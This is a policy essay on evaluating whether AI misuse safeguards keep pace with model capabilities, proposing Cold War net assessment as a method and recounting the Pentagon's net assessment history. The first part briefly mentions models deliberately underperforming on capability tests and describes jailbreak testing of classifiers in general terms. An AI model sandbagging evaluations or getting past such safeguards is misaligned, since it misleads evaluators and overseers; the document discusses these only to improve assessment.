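# Net assessment methods for judging whether AI safeguards keep pace with model capabilities

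## Capabilities, safeguards and the comparison between them

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. These tests alone cannot show whether a release is safe, because the danger also depends on the protections around the model and on how well society can withstand an attack. Evaluators therefore have to compare a model's capabilities with the protections against their misuse, and because both keep changing, they also have to judge whether the protections are improving as fast as the models. Net assessment, which American defense analysts developed during the Cold War to compare U.S. and Soviet forces, is one method for making such comparisons.

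On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that models of this class are good enough at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. Fable 5 went on general sale behind classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity classifiers turned off, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies.

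Anthropic reached opposite decisions from the same finding about capability, judging the model fit for everyone with the classifiers on but for almost no one with them off. In April, it had withheld a model of similar ability from the public when it had no safeguards it considered strong enough.

Three days after the June launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, which in practice forced Anthropic to switch both off for every customer. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that, as it understood the order, officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July. If Anthropic understood the order correctly, officials had changed their minds about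 the model's safeguards while its capabilities stayed the same.

### Abilities, protections and what remains

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when its testers try to bring out its full ability. A model trained to decline questions about pathogens will do badly on a pathogen exam even if it could answer correctly, so testers have to find out whether a low score comes from a lack of knowledge, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

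The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a series of reports on how its members assess model capabilities. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from April 2025, covers the main methods. The cheapest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe, which takes days. Testers can also look for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the ability to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. The most realistic and most expensive method is to simulate a large part of an attack. Some novices get the model, others get only ordinary tools, and the testers compare how many in each group succeed. The difference is the model's uplift, the extra chance of success it gives a person attempting harm over the tools already available.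 Even this is not a close measure of real danger, because the organizers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone.

A safeguard is a measure a developer takes to prevent harm. Examples include training a model to refuse, filtering its answers, limiting who may use it, and securing its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a stolen copy. Monitoring means watching a model's use, actions or written reasoning to detect harm and respond. The difference can be small. Fable 5's classifiers are a safeguard because they intervene before the model answers. Anthropic also monitors use by keeping 30 days of traffic so that its staff can find attacks spread over many requests. Some developers use the terms differently. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists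 monitoring as one of three safeguards. The distinction still matters because monitoring prevents harm only if somebody responds in time.

Institutional defenses are protections outside the developer, such as software patching, the screening of DNA orders, public health services and incident response.

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after accounting for safeguards, monitoring and institutional defenses. Companies often define residual risk more narrowly. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for instance, the company commits to analyzing the risk left after "our mitigations", meaning its own measures.

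### The two-stage process

Developers usually assess a model's capabilities first and its safeguards second. The Frontier Model Forum described the common pattern in a June 2025 report on mitigations, its term for safeguards, monitoring and developers' help to outside defenders. A company first runs capability evaluations to determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. If it has, the company applies the safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

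For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

Only models whose measured capabilities reach the threshold must go on to the second stage, the safeguard assessment. This is a weak point. If a company sets the threshold too high, or its testers fail to elicit a capability the model has, the model never gets a safeguard assessment, and nobody has a reason under this process to look for the mistake.

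In the second stage, testers examine each safeguard alone and then all of them together. For a classifier, they might measure how much harmful material it catches and how often it blocks harmless requests. To test the whole system, they hire people to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many developers give these attackers at least as much access as they expect a real adversary to have, so that the test is less likely to underestimate the risk. Some have also begun to estimate residual risk by combining the effort a bypass takes with experts' guesses about how many people would try, how skilled they are and how long they would persist. They then check which of those guesses affects the estimate most.

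A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found measures against misuse of released models in all twelve and capability thresholds in nine. Such frameworks began as voluntary promises but are now partly required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bill has already inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois. OpenAI now has a separate document for its regulatory obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

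Frameworks differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Some list the required safeguards in advance, while others call for a fresh judgment of overall risk once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic has moved from the first design toward the second. Its policy used to pair each threshold with a set of required safeguards, but since February 2026 it has recommended that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. (A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The change is understandable, given how hard it is to write the right list two years ahead, but it makes the framework depend much more on the quality of the judgment.

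### What the process leaves open

No framework yet explains convincingly how strong safeguards must be. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, so the strictness of the rule depends largely on what "sufficiently" means. One critic, in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the general directions of the safeguards were fine but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, or which mitigations will be needed.

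Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Quantitative thresholds would at least make it possible to tell when a company has broken its commitments. But the Forum's capability report says that getting from even the most realistic simulation to a quantitative estimate of real-world risk is fundamentally difficult, and that there is no consensus on how to do it. A few companies do rely on benchmark scores, but these measure a model's performance rather than the harm that outside critics want quantified.

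Assessors also have to choose what to measure against. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts a fixed baseline with one that moves as other developers release models. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back careful companies while others carry on with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release adds only a little risk but the total keeps growing. The Forum did not settle which baseline to use.

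The two-stage process makes nobody responsible for measuring defenses outside the company. The Forum expects developers to support these defenses, by sharing information about threats or helping to improve DNA screening, and notes that developers will often not be the main actors. Yet the harm from a model that finds software flaws depends heavily on how quickly the software's owners fix them. A company can test its own classifier in a week, but it has no comparable view of how hospitals and water utilities patch their software. Thinking Machines Lab, a developer that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, has gone further than most on this. Because publication is irreversible, the company cannot count on tightening its safeguards later. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) therefore poses two questions before a release, "Is the model safe?" and "Is the ecosystem ready?"

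Findings also go out of date. Safeguards weaken as attackers discover new ways around them, and some detectors need retraining for every new version of a model. Anthropic responds by publishing a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Three months is a long time at the current pace. Anthropic decided to sell a model of this class to the public only two months after deciding to withhold one, and the government's reversal took less than three weeks. The rules change too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the last of these as current on 2 December.

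### Comparing two moving sides

Net assessment is a comparison of two competing sides, studied together and over time. It diagnoses the balance between them without recommending a policy.

A net assessment of AI would compare the harm that models make possible with the safeguards, monitoring and institutional defenses against it. Nobody appears to have published such a study under that name, so it is unclear how well the method carries over from armies to software. It is worth trying because risk can grow even while safeguards improve. Suppose that residual risk equals inherent risk multiplied by the share of harm that gets past every protection. A company's new model carries four times the inherent risk of the old one, and better filters cut the share that gets through from 2 percent to 1 percent. The filter team can truthfully report that it has halved the leakage, but residual risk has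 doubled, since four times one half is two.

In practice, a model's capabilities affect how well its safeguards hold up. Anthropic said of Fable 5 that abilities worth money to criminals give them a reason to keep attacking the safeguards. The same filter may therefore work on a weaker model but fail on a stronger one.

Developers already compare capabilities and safeguards informally. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about its safeguards, and wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security must stay ahead of the risks. In November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was ready to wait longer if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week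 delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Both decisions relied on a view of how fast safeguards were improving relative to capabilities, which neither a capability score nor a jailbreak test could have provided alone.

### Who should judge

People who call for "independent" assessment of AI models may mean any of three arrangements, and an argument for one often does not support another.

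Separation by subject means that different people judge capabilities and safeguards. A company would meet this standard if one team ran the trial with novices in the laboratory and another team, with its own leader and its own report, tried to break the classifiers. The usual process does not require this. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes internal assessment teams carrying out both stages, which allows the same people to do both.

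Separation from the decision means that assessors do not decide on release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. At Anthropic, experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. That report covers both capabilities and mitigations, so Anthropic separates assessors from the decision without separating assessments by subject. The Forum argues that separation from the decision lets technical experts make judgments without direct pressure from the project.

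Separation from the developer is the most demanding requirement. The assessors must not work for the developer, and the developer must not choose or pay them. A state inspectorate with a legal right to examine any model would qualify. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers partly meet this requirement. A reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies to survive. But Anthropic still selects the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

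Separation by subject is the least familiar of these and the hardest to judge in advance. Someone who knows that the filters are excellent may be tempted to accept an alarming capability result too readily, and having separate teams assess capabilities and safeguards would remove that temptation. The separation could also do harm, because the strength a filter needs depends on what the model can do, and a team that doesn't know this may set the wrong standard.

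Whether a net assessment, which studies capabilities and safeguards together and over time, gives a better basis for release decisions than the two-stage process remains an open question. Another is whether having different people judge capabilities and safeguards improves either judgment.

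## How the Pentagon compared American and Soviet forces

Net assessment began as a remedy for a division of labor. In the early Cold War, the American armed services knew their own forces and plans, the civilian intelligence agencies studied the Soviet Union, and each side guarded what it knew. *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) gives an example of the harm this caused. In the 1950s, analysts at RAND, a defense research organization, estimated how much damage Soviet bombers could do to the United States. The bombers' engines were so unreliable that few could have crossed the Arctic, but only a handful of intelligence officials knew this, and secrecy rules barred them from telling anyone. RAND therefore overstated the threat, and its readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that the analysis was missing anything.

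"Net" means the same here as in "net profit", which is revenue minus costs. A net assessor sets one side's actions against the other's in a single study.

Andrew Marshall, an economist by training, built an office around this idea. He worked at RAND from 1949 to 1972 and then briefly on the staff of the National Security Council. From October 1973 until 2015, he directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

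### What Marshall asked for

Marshall had argued in a 1966 paper that a country's military power can be estimated only relative to another country's. He also doubted that counting weapons was enough. In 1940 the French and British had roughly as many troops and as much equipment as the Germans, but lost within weeks, largely because the Germans had found better ways to use theirs.

*Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) quotes the 1972 and 1973 memoranda in which Marshall turned these views into a program. A net assessment was to be a "careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. It would cover doctrine, training, logistics and how well weapons were likely to work in different conditions. It would also cover how each side designed and bought its equipment, because this determines what a weapon costs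 and how long it takes to arrive. An intelligence agency's threat assessment covered only the adversary, whereas Marshall wanted one document that also covered American forces, programs and policies.

He wanted the document to answer four questions: whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what was causing it. A count of Soviet tanks helps a little in judging how big the problem is, but hardly at all with the other questions.

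Marshall admitted he had no procedure for answering them. In 1972 he thought the necessary analytic methods did not exist and the most productive resource available was "sustained hard intellectual effort". He distrusted systems analysis, the combination of operations research and cost-benefit calculation that had dominated the Pentagon in the 1960s, because it reduced complicated problems to the parts that could be quantified. Early net assessments were rough. A Department of Defense (1974) memo to the writer of a naval net assessment, apparently from Marshall, said the assessment's message was essentially correct but its measures were "still rather crude", and that anyone moderately expert could partly discredit them.

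### Six perspectives and four pillars

Bracken teaches at Yale and has worked with net assessment practitioners for many years. He calls net assessment a practice, like managing a business, and describes it through six perspectives.

Net assessment studies strategic interaction, since each side's policy should take account of how the other will react. Those reactions come from large organizations that break big problems into small ones and do not always put the pieces back together, so game theory, which models each side as a single reasoning player, has never proved very useful to net assessors. They also study how bureaucracies behave. The Soviet Union did not build the weapons best matched to American weaknesses. Design bureaus with political influence or famous engineers got more than their share of the money, and an American analyst who assumed the resulting arsenal followed a careful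 plan would have misunderstood it.

The method also requires looking at longer time spans than governments usually consider, because officials think in news cycles and presidential terms. China's forces change little from one year to the next, but Bracken points out that over twenty years the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan rose from almost none to more than 800. Perceptions tend to lag behind such changes. In a book published in October 1941, the journalist John Gunther called Britain the strongest military power in Asia, based on interviews with leaders across the region, and within a few months Japan had proved him wrong.

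Net assessors also look for neglected questions. In the 1970s, Bracken heard the strategist Herman Kahn tell a Pentagon audience that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official challenged this, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on the subject for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it. Neglected questions matter because an organization can improve a bad estimate but may not notice that it has no estimate at all.

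An asymmetry is a difference in how two sides compete that you can't see from counting their strengths. Bracken's example is General Motors. In the 1970s it watched Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel and hired from the same labor markets. But Toyota and Nissan, which managed inventory and production in a fundamentally different way, took the market.

Bracken's remaining perspective is that a strategy has many parts that must fit together. "A military second to none" is not a strategy, because it leaves out who gets what, which tactics they will use, and whether a given ally adds to or drains American power.

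Skypek divides the work into four pillars: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. He takes them from Eliot Cohen, a former assistant to Marshall. The pillars are closer to the chapters of a study than Bracken's perspectives, which are ways of looking at a problem. Skypek shows how the pillars connect with an example of two imaginary neighbors, Green and Orange. Green buys combat aircraft for ten years but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy grows and it buys the munitions. An analyst who had followed the trend would have seen that one more purchase could upset the balance. The analyst next reads Green's air doctrine for signs of a shift from defense to attack. The asymmetry is that Green now leads in the air while Orange is stronger on land and at sea, so each will prepare for a different war.

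In the last step, the analyst builds scenarios by projecting the trends forward twenty or twenty-five years, then tests them, often in a war game where a Red team and a Blue team compete and a Control team referees. The players have to make decisions as the other side would, which guards against mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do.

Net assessment does not require elaborate mathematics. Bracken advises analysts to "model simple and think complex", because the most uncertain assumptions in large computer models tend to be where few readers will find them.

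### Why it stops at a diagnosis

Marshall wanted assessors to diagnose problems and opportunities and to leave recommendations to others. The usual reason, which Bracken gives, is that choosing a strategy is the policymaker's job. Also, an analyst who has recommended a new tank has an interest in finding the tank balance alarming, and readers who dislike the tank have an excuse to ignore the analysis. A diagnosis can also be useful to people who favor different policies. If NATO would mobilize too slowly, for example, its members could station more troops in Germany, improve their warning systems or negotiate limits on Soviet deployments.

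In practice, it was hard to keep diagnosis separate from policy advice. Barry Watts, who worked for Marshall, told Skypek that the office's assessments of 1977 to 1979 went from the defense secretary to the White House and into Presidential Directive 59, which changed American plans for nuclear war in 1980. That may only mean that somebody acted on a good diagnosis. But The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (2014), a hostile review of an admiring biography, argues that Marshall consistently had a policy agenda, which was that the United States should prepare for a very long rivalry and be able to fight and win a nuclear war. In a 1972 report for RAND, he had called the arms competition "for planning purposes, endless".

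Skypek writes that net assessors regard relations between states as inherently competitive rather than cooperative. This assumption leads analysts to find advantages to exploit more readily than opportunities for both sides to disarm, even when they make no recommendations.

### Counting forces in Central Europe

Cold War analysts put the most effort into comparing long-range nuclear weapons and into comparing the forces of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in Central Europe. They usually began the European comparison by counting troops, divisions, tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. The U.S. intelligence community's *National Intelligence Estimate 11-14-75* (1975) described the Soviets as committed to keeping a visible numerical edge in several of these, including divisions and tanks.

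The same estimate judged that the Soviets, despite their numerical edge, believed both alliances were deterred from starting a war. According to a briefing by the CIA (1976), the Soviets held back mainly because NATO could escalate to nuclear war. NATO could also mount a conventional defense strong enough to keep them from seizing territory quickly.

Division totals were misleading partly because divisions varied in size and strength. American divisions were much larger than Soviet ones, so comparing totals could make the Pact look too strong. Totals could also hide growth in Soviet forces. During one stretch of the Soviet buildup, the number of Soviet divisions in the region changed little, but the Soviets added many troops outside the divisions and gave the divisions better weapons. Anyone counting only divisions would have missed a large increase in the Soviet ability to attack and thought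 the Pact weaker than it was.

Tank totals had a different flaw. A defender does not need to match an attacker tank for tank, because missiles, mines, aircraft and artillery also destroy tanks. The useful comparison is between the attacker's tanks and everything the defender can use to stop them, though that total is harder to calculate.

Readiness changed the numbers more than anything else. The Pact kept many of its units below full strength in peacetime and relied on reservists, civilian trucks and the railways to fill them out in a crisis. According to the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Forces for Operations Against NATO* (1973), the Pact had some 60 divisions in Eastern Europe opposite the central part of NATO's front. Of these, 33 needed no mobilization and another 18 were understrength, but all 51 could fight immediately. An analyst could defend any of three totals, and the table below compares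 each with a NATO force of 30 divisions, a round number used only to simplify the arithmetic.

| Pact divisions included | Number | Ratio to 30 NATO divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only those needing no mobilization | 33 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Those plus the understrength divisions available at once | 51 | 1.7 to 1 |
| All divisions in Eastern Europe opposite the central front | about 60 | 2 to 1 |

The two sides look nearly even in the first total, but NATO is outnumbered two to one in the last. An official who wanted a larger or smaller defense budget could pick the row that supported it without misstating any facts.

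Time complicates the comparison further, because NATO would mobilize too. Suppose, again with invented numbers for NATO, that the Pact starts with 33 ready divisions and NATO with 30. The Pact takes a week to bring all 60 of its divisions to full strength, while NATO's governments spend that week arguing about whether the threat is real. On the seventh day the ratio is 2 to 1. If NATO then adds 15 divisions during the second week, the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1. NATO is in the most danger between peace and full mobilization, and the extent of that danger depends heavily on how quickly its politicians believe a warning. Comparing only peacetime forces or only fully mobilized ones would not reveal this.

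Training also matters, because newly mobilized reservists do not fight as well as a unit that has exercised together all year. If the analyst counts the 27 divisions that were not fully ready at half their nominal value, the ratio on the seventh day drops from 2 to about 1.6. The choice of one half is a judgment, and it changes the result as much as thousands of tanks would.

The quality of the troops was uncertain even in the units that were ready. Soviet war plans gave the East European allies an important role, but those allies lagged behind the Soviets in modern equipment. Marshall's office also sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés, which provided evidence that a table of forces leaves out. According to The National Interest, the interviews revealed deep ethnic divisions and serious demographic problems in the Red Army.

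Congress wanted comparisons of its own. The Congressional Budget Office published a study called *Assessing the NATO/Warsaw Pact Military Balance* in 1977. A decade later Congress ordered another assessment from a Conventional Defense Study Group, whose papers dealt with readiness, mobilization, uncertainty and sustainability (how long each side could keep fighting).

By then the argument had moved into the academic journals. Scholars including Barry Posen and John Mearsheimer were optimists who thought NATO had a good chance of holding its line. Cohen accused them of relying too much on force structure and too little on how the Soviets meant to fight. Skypek sides with Cohen. The National Interest calls Cohen's alternative "Delphic" and notes that the quick American victory over Iraq in 1991 fits the optimists' expectations better. That is weak evidence, since Iraq was not the Soviet Union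 and the coalition had months to assemble its forces undisturbed. Still, it is fair to say that the critics of counting found it easier to show what was wrong with the optimists' numbers than to produce a firmer answer of their own.

### The Soviet military burden

Marshall's admirers base much of their case for him on his work on Soviet military spending. Andrew Krepinevich and Watts, who both served under him and wrote the biography that The National Interest reviewed, suggest that his effort to measure the Soviet defense burden accurately may have been his most important contribution to American strategy in the last decade of the Cold War.

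The burden is the share of a country's economic output that goes to its military. Estimates of Soviet military spending and output could both be far off, because the Soviet government hid its military budget and nobody knew the real size of an economy without market prices. If military spending is 13 units and output is 100, the burden is 13 percent. If output is really only 80, the burden is more than 16 percent.

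In the 1970s the CIA abruptly revised its view of Soviet defense spending. Business Week reported at the time that the agency now put spending at 11 to 13 percent of national output and thought that share had been flat or falling between 1970 and 1975. Some experts believed instead that the share had risen steadily, from no more than 9 percent in 1960 to 14 or 15 percent in 1975. The gap between 13 and 14 percent is small, but the two trends lead to opposite answers to Marshall's third question, whether things are getting better or worse.

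Even if analysts had agreed on the size of the Soviet defense burden, they could have disagreed about what it meant. A rising burden could show that the Soviets were giving their forces ever higher priority, as the CIA's critics in Business Week believed, or equally that military spending was straining the economy and could not be sustained for long. The first reading suggests urgency, while the second suggests patience. The National Interest questions why Marshall considered a possibly endless competition so pressing if he knew that the Soviet economy was in deep trouble.

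The review makes three further objections. According to a declassified CIA history, the agency's publications had shown by the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union would not become the world's leading economic power, so Marshall was not alone in seeing its weakness. He had also consistently but wrongly believed that the Soviets used their strategic resources more efficiently than the Americans did. And in a 1991 letter to a senior CIA official, he called the agency's estimates of Soviet defense programs the "major foundation" of his office's report on military investment. The letter makes it less likely that he had been fighting those estimates for years, though he may only have been being polite.

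On this evidence, Marshall deserves credit for keeping attention on an important question that others might have dropped, which is what Bracken says net assessment does best. The stronger claim that he was right and the CIA was wrong is much less certain. The later Soviet collapse does not settle it, because a heavy military burden was only one of its possible causes.

The office's other claimed successes include drawing attention to Asia as an arena of military competition well before the end of the Cold War and producing a widely read report in 1992 on how new technology might change warfare. The National Interest argues that many strategists saw China's rise without a net assessment, and that Marshall's preoccupation with China and advanced weapons led him to overlook terrorism before September 2001.

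### Secrecy, vagueness and dependence on one man

Outsiders can check very little of this. The National Interest counts roughly twenty-five net assessments from the office over four decades, and the government had declassified only one of them, the 1992 report. They typically ran to 100 pages or more and compared American weapons and policies with those of other countries, down to what The Washington Times (2016) called the "most secret details". Critics in the military and Congress told the newspaper that the office wrote too few assessments and spent most of its $20 million annual budget on outside research of uneven value.

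Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a candid account of where American forces are weak would be valuable to an enemy. Cohen also noted that the services were already reluctant to give a civilian office unflattering evaluations of themselves. They would have been even more reluctant if they had expected those evaluations to become public. However, Skypek and Bracken both say that much of the information useful to a net assessor is publicly available, and the more that is true, the harder it is to explain why nearly all the results stayed secret. The government could at least have released the older assessments with the sensitive figures removed.

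The method's vagueness is a more serious problem than its secrecy, because declassification would not fix it. Marshall once advised Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to think of the competition with the Soviets as a game of chess, but did not tell him what moves to make. In 1999, after almost twenty years of studying how technology was changing war, he wrote that analysts still lacked a framework for judging the effects of information warfare. An article in The National Interest suggests that net assessment lasted so long because it was too vague to be proved wrong.

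Marshall's defenders answer that prediction was never his goal. He wrote in 2000 that one of his office's biggest contributions had been "a better way of thinking about the military balance". This is a reasonable aim, but a better way of thinking ought to lead to some better judgments, and a diagnosis can be tested if it is precise enough. "The Pact's advantage in the first week of mobilization will grow over the next five years unless NATO shortens its warning time" is a diagnosis without a recommendation, and in five years a reader could say whether it was right. The method allows assessors to write such sentences but doesn't require them to.

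The method is also hard to learn from outside. Skypek found no textbooks, only a few articles by former practitioners and courses at a handful of universities, and concluded that people learn net assessment mostly by apprenticeship. Marshall's office had a staff of twelve when The Nation profiled him at 78 in *The Man From ONA*. Its alumni went on to universities, industry and think tanks, and jokingly called themselves graduates of St. Andrew's Prep. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015), a generally admiring biographical study, describes them as a small and intensely loyal circle that quietly protected Marshall's reputation.

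Loyalty matters here because Marshall's own colleagues wrote much of the record. Krepinevich and Watts's think tank reportedly received almost $3 million a year from Marshall's office, about 40 percent of its budget, and Watts is also one of Skypek's main sources on the office's influence. Their testimony may well be accurate, since insiders know things that others do not, but it comes from people Marshall trained or paid.

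By Watts's account, Marshall's net assessments had their greatest effect under Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, and their least under Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger. The method had not changed, so its effect must have depended a good deal on whether the secretary wanted to read the results. Marshall was also the only director for more than forty years, so it is hard to separate what the method achieved from what he would have achieved with any other.

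Supporters believe net assessment can outlast Andrew Marshall, who led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. *Measures of Power* (2019), published shortly after his death by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defended the method's continuing usefulness. When the Pentagon moved in 2025 to end the office as an autonomous center, CNAS (2025) urged it to reconsider, arguing that the office had repeatedly produced important insights by challenging conventional wisdom.

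Bracken answers the charge of apprenticeship by arguing that net assessment consists of skills people can practice and improve. He compares it to investing on Wall Street, where everybody sees much the same company accounts but some people make far more money from them than others. The comparison is a good one, except that an investor's clients can look up the returns to judge whether the skill is real, and almost nobody outside the government could check Marshall's results in that way.

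## Which American agency was allowed to make the comparison

The secrecy that led RAND to overstate the Soviet bomber threat separated information by subject, though nobody had planned it as a safeguard. By 1951, officials had noticed that neither the armed services nor the intelligence agencies could assess the US-Soviet military balance alone. They spent the next twenty-two years arguing about who should combine what each group knew.

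Sharing information would not have corrected every mistake of the period. Between 1955 and 1957 the intelligence agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, attributes this "bomber gap" to limited information and wrong assumptions about what the Soviets needed. The CIA corrected the figure by 1958, with the help of U-2 reconnaissance flights. No reorganization could have produced the right number before then, because nobody in Washington had it.

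### The first joint reports

In August 1951 the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defense advisers, asked for a joint estimate of the harm the Soviet Union could do to the continental United States as of mid-1952. It assigned the work to the director of central intelligence, together with the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officers) and two interdepartmental committees on domestic security. The estimate combined the agencies' separate contributions. It reached the Council in October 1952, months after the date it described, with a note from the director listing its shortcomings and asking for a better arrangement.

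*Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, a 1954 memorandum on next steps, describes how widely the necessary knowledge was spread across the government.

| Part of the comparison | Who was mainly responsible for it |
|---|---|
| Soviet capabilities for open attack and defense | CIA and the other foreign intelligence agencies |
| Soviet capabilities for clandestine attack | A domestic security committee, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission |
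| Soviet strategy | All the intelligence agencies |
| American military defenses and retaliatory forces | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| American civil defenses | Two civilian mobilization and civil defense agencies |
| American internal security | The other domestic security committee |
| Damage to expected American targets | Department of Defense and the two civilian agencies |

These parts depend on one another. The Soviets would choose their targets partly by where they thought American defenses were weak, so intelligence officers could not estimate Soviet strategy without knowing about those defenses. The CIA concluded that analysts had to work through the war from the Soviet side, which they could not do by collecting one paper from each agency.

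A second attempt, which the president approved in January 1953, went better. Idwal Edwards, a retired Air Force general, chaired a small group from the same four bodies. Its members kept exchanging material and revising their estimates, and finished in four months. They used probable figures for Soviet strength, whereas the first report had mostly used maximum ones. But four months was too short to settle some questions, such as how much of its nuclear stockpile the Soviet Union would aim at the United States. The domestic security agencies apparently thought the group had underestimated the chance that Soviet agents would smuggle in a bomb. According to the CIA, reorganizing could not resolve that kind of dispute, because it depended on how much risk Soviet leaders would accept.

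In 1953 another committee proposed that the Joint Chiefs and the CIA estimate the attack and a separate group estimate the damage. AI developers similarly assess capabilities first and safeguards second. The CIA thought the committee's division could work if the damage group calculated the effects of several assumed sizes of attack, without having to know which was most likely. The damage group's chairman would then join the main group for the final evaluation.

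An AI company could use this method. Its safeguards team could measure how long the filters hold against attackers at several assumed skill levels, and the capability team's findings would show which levels mattered. The teams would test separately, then work together at the end.

The CIA was also protecting its own authority. The Joint Chiefs believed the Defense Department could prepare the evaluations itself and call on other agencies as needed. The CIA objected that this would overlook its director's legal responsibility for foreign intelligence, and proposed that the director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs share the job.

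### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

The Council created a new subcommittee in June 1954 and soon made the arrangement permanent. Historians give different starting dates for the resulting Net Evaluation Subcommittee because they disagree about which predecessors to count. Schutte begins with the Edwards group in 1953, while the National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014) gives 1955.

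*NSC 5816* (1958), President Eisenhower's National Security Council directive, sets out how the subcommittee worked. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs presided. The other members were the director of central intelligence, the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission and the civil defense office, and the chairmen of the two domestic security committees. Member agencies lent the staff, and the president chose the staff director. The subcommittee could demand relevant information from any agency, subject to security rules. Each November it reported to the Council on the likely results of a nuclear war fought about three years later, and it was supposed to report sooner if something changed the balance.

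Eisenhower gave disagreement some protection. Members sat as individuals, their dissents were to appear in footnotes, and the staff director could send the president additional comments through the chairman. But the president approved the assumptions behind each report and decided who could read it. The rules also warned against putting too much sensitive information in one document, even though the group's purpose was to combine information. In 1959 the staff director, General Thomas Hickey, prepared a study of which Soviet targets to threaten in order to deter an attack. Even the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, a full member of the subcommittee, did not know about it. The study became a starting point for the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan.

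The annual findings grew bleaker. In 1958 the subcommittee imagined a Soviet attack with 553 nuclear weapons that would kill 50 million of 179 million Americans, and still judged that the balance of strength would favor the United States. It reached a similar verdict in 1962. A year later it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage in a full nuclear exchange, even if the United States struck first, and President Kennedy concluded that the two had reached a stalemate. A body under the top US military officer had therefore weakened the case for a first strike, which remained an option in the military's war plan. Assessors with a stake in the answer can evidently report unwelcome findings, at least when the evidence is this one-sided.

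The staff also did more than diagnose. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked Hickey to help determine how many missiles and bombers the country would need. Hickey's final report proposed several new weapons, and McNamara's comptroller thought its requirements were exaggerated.

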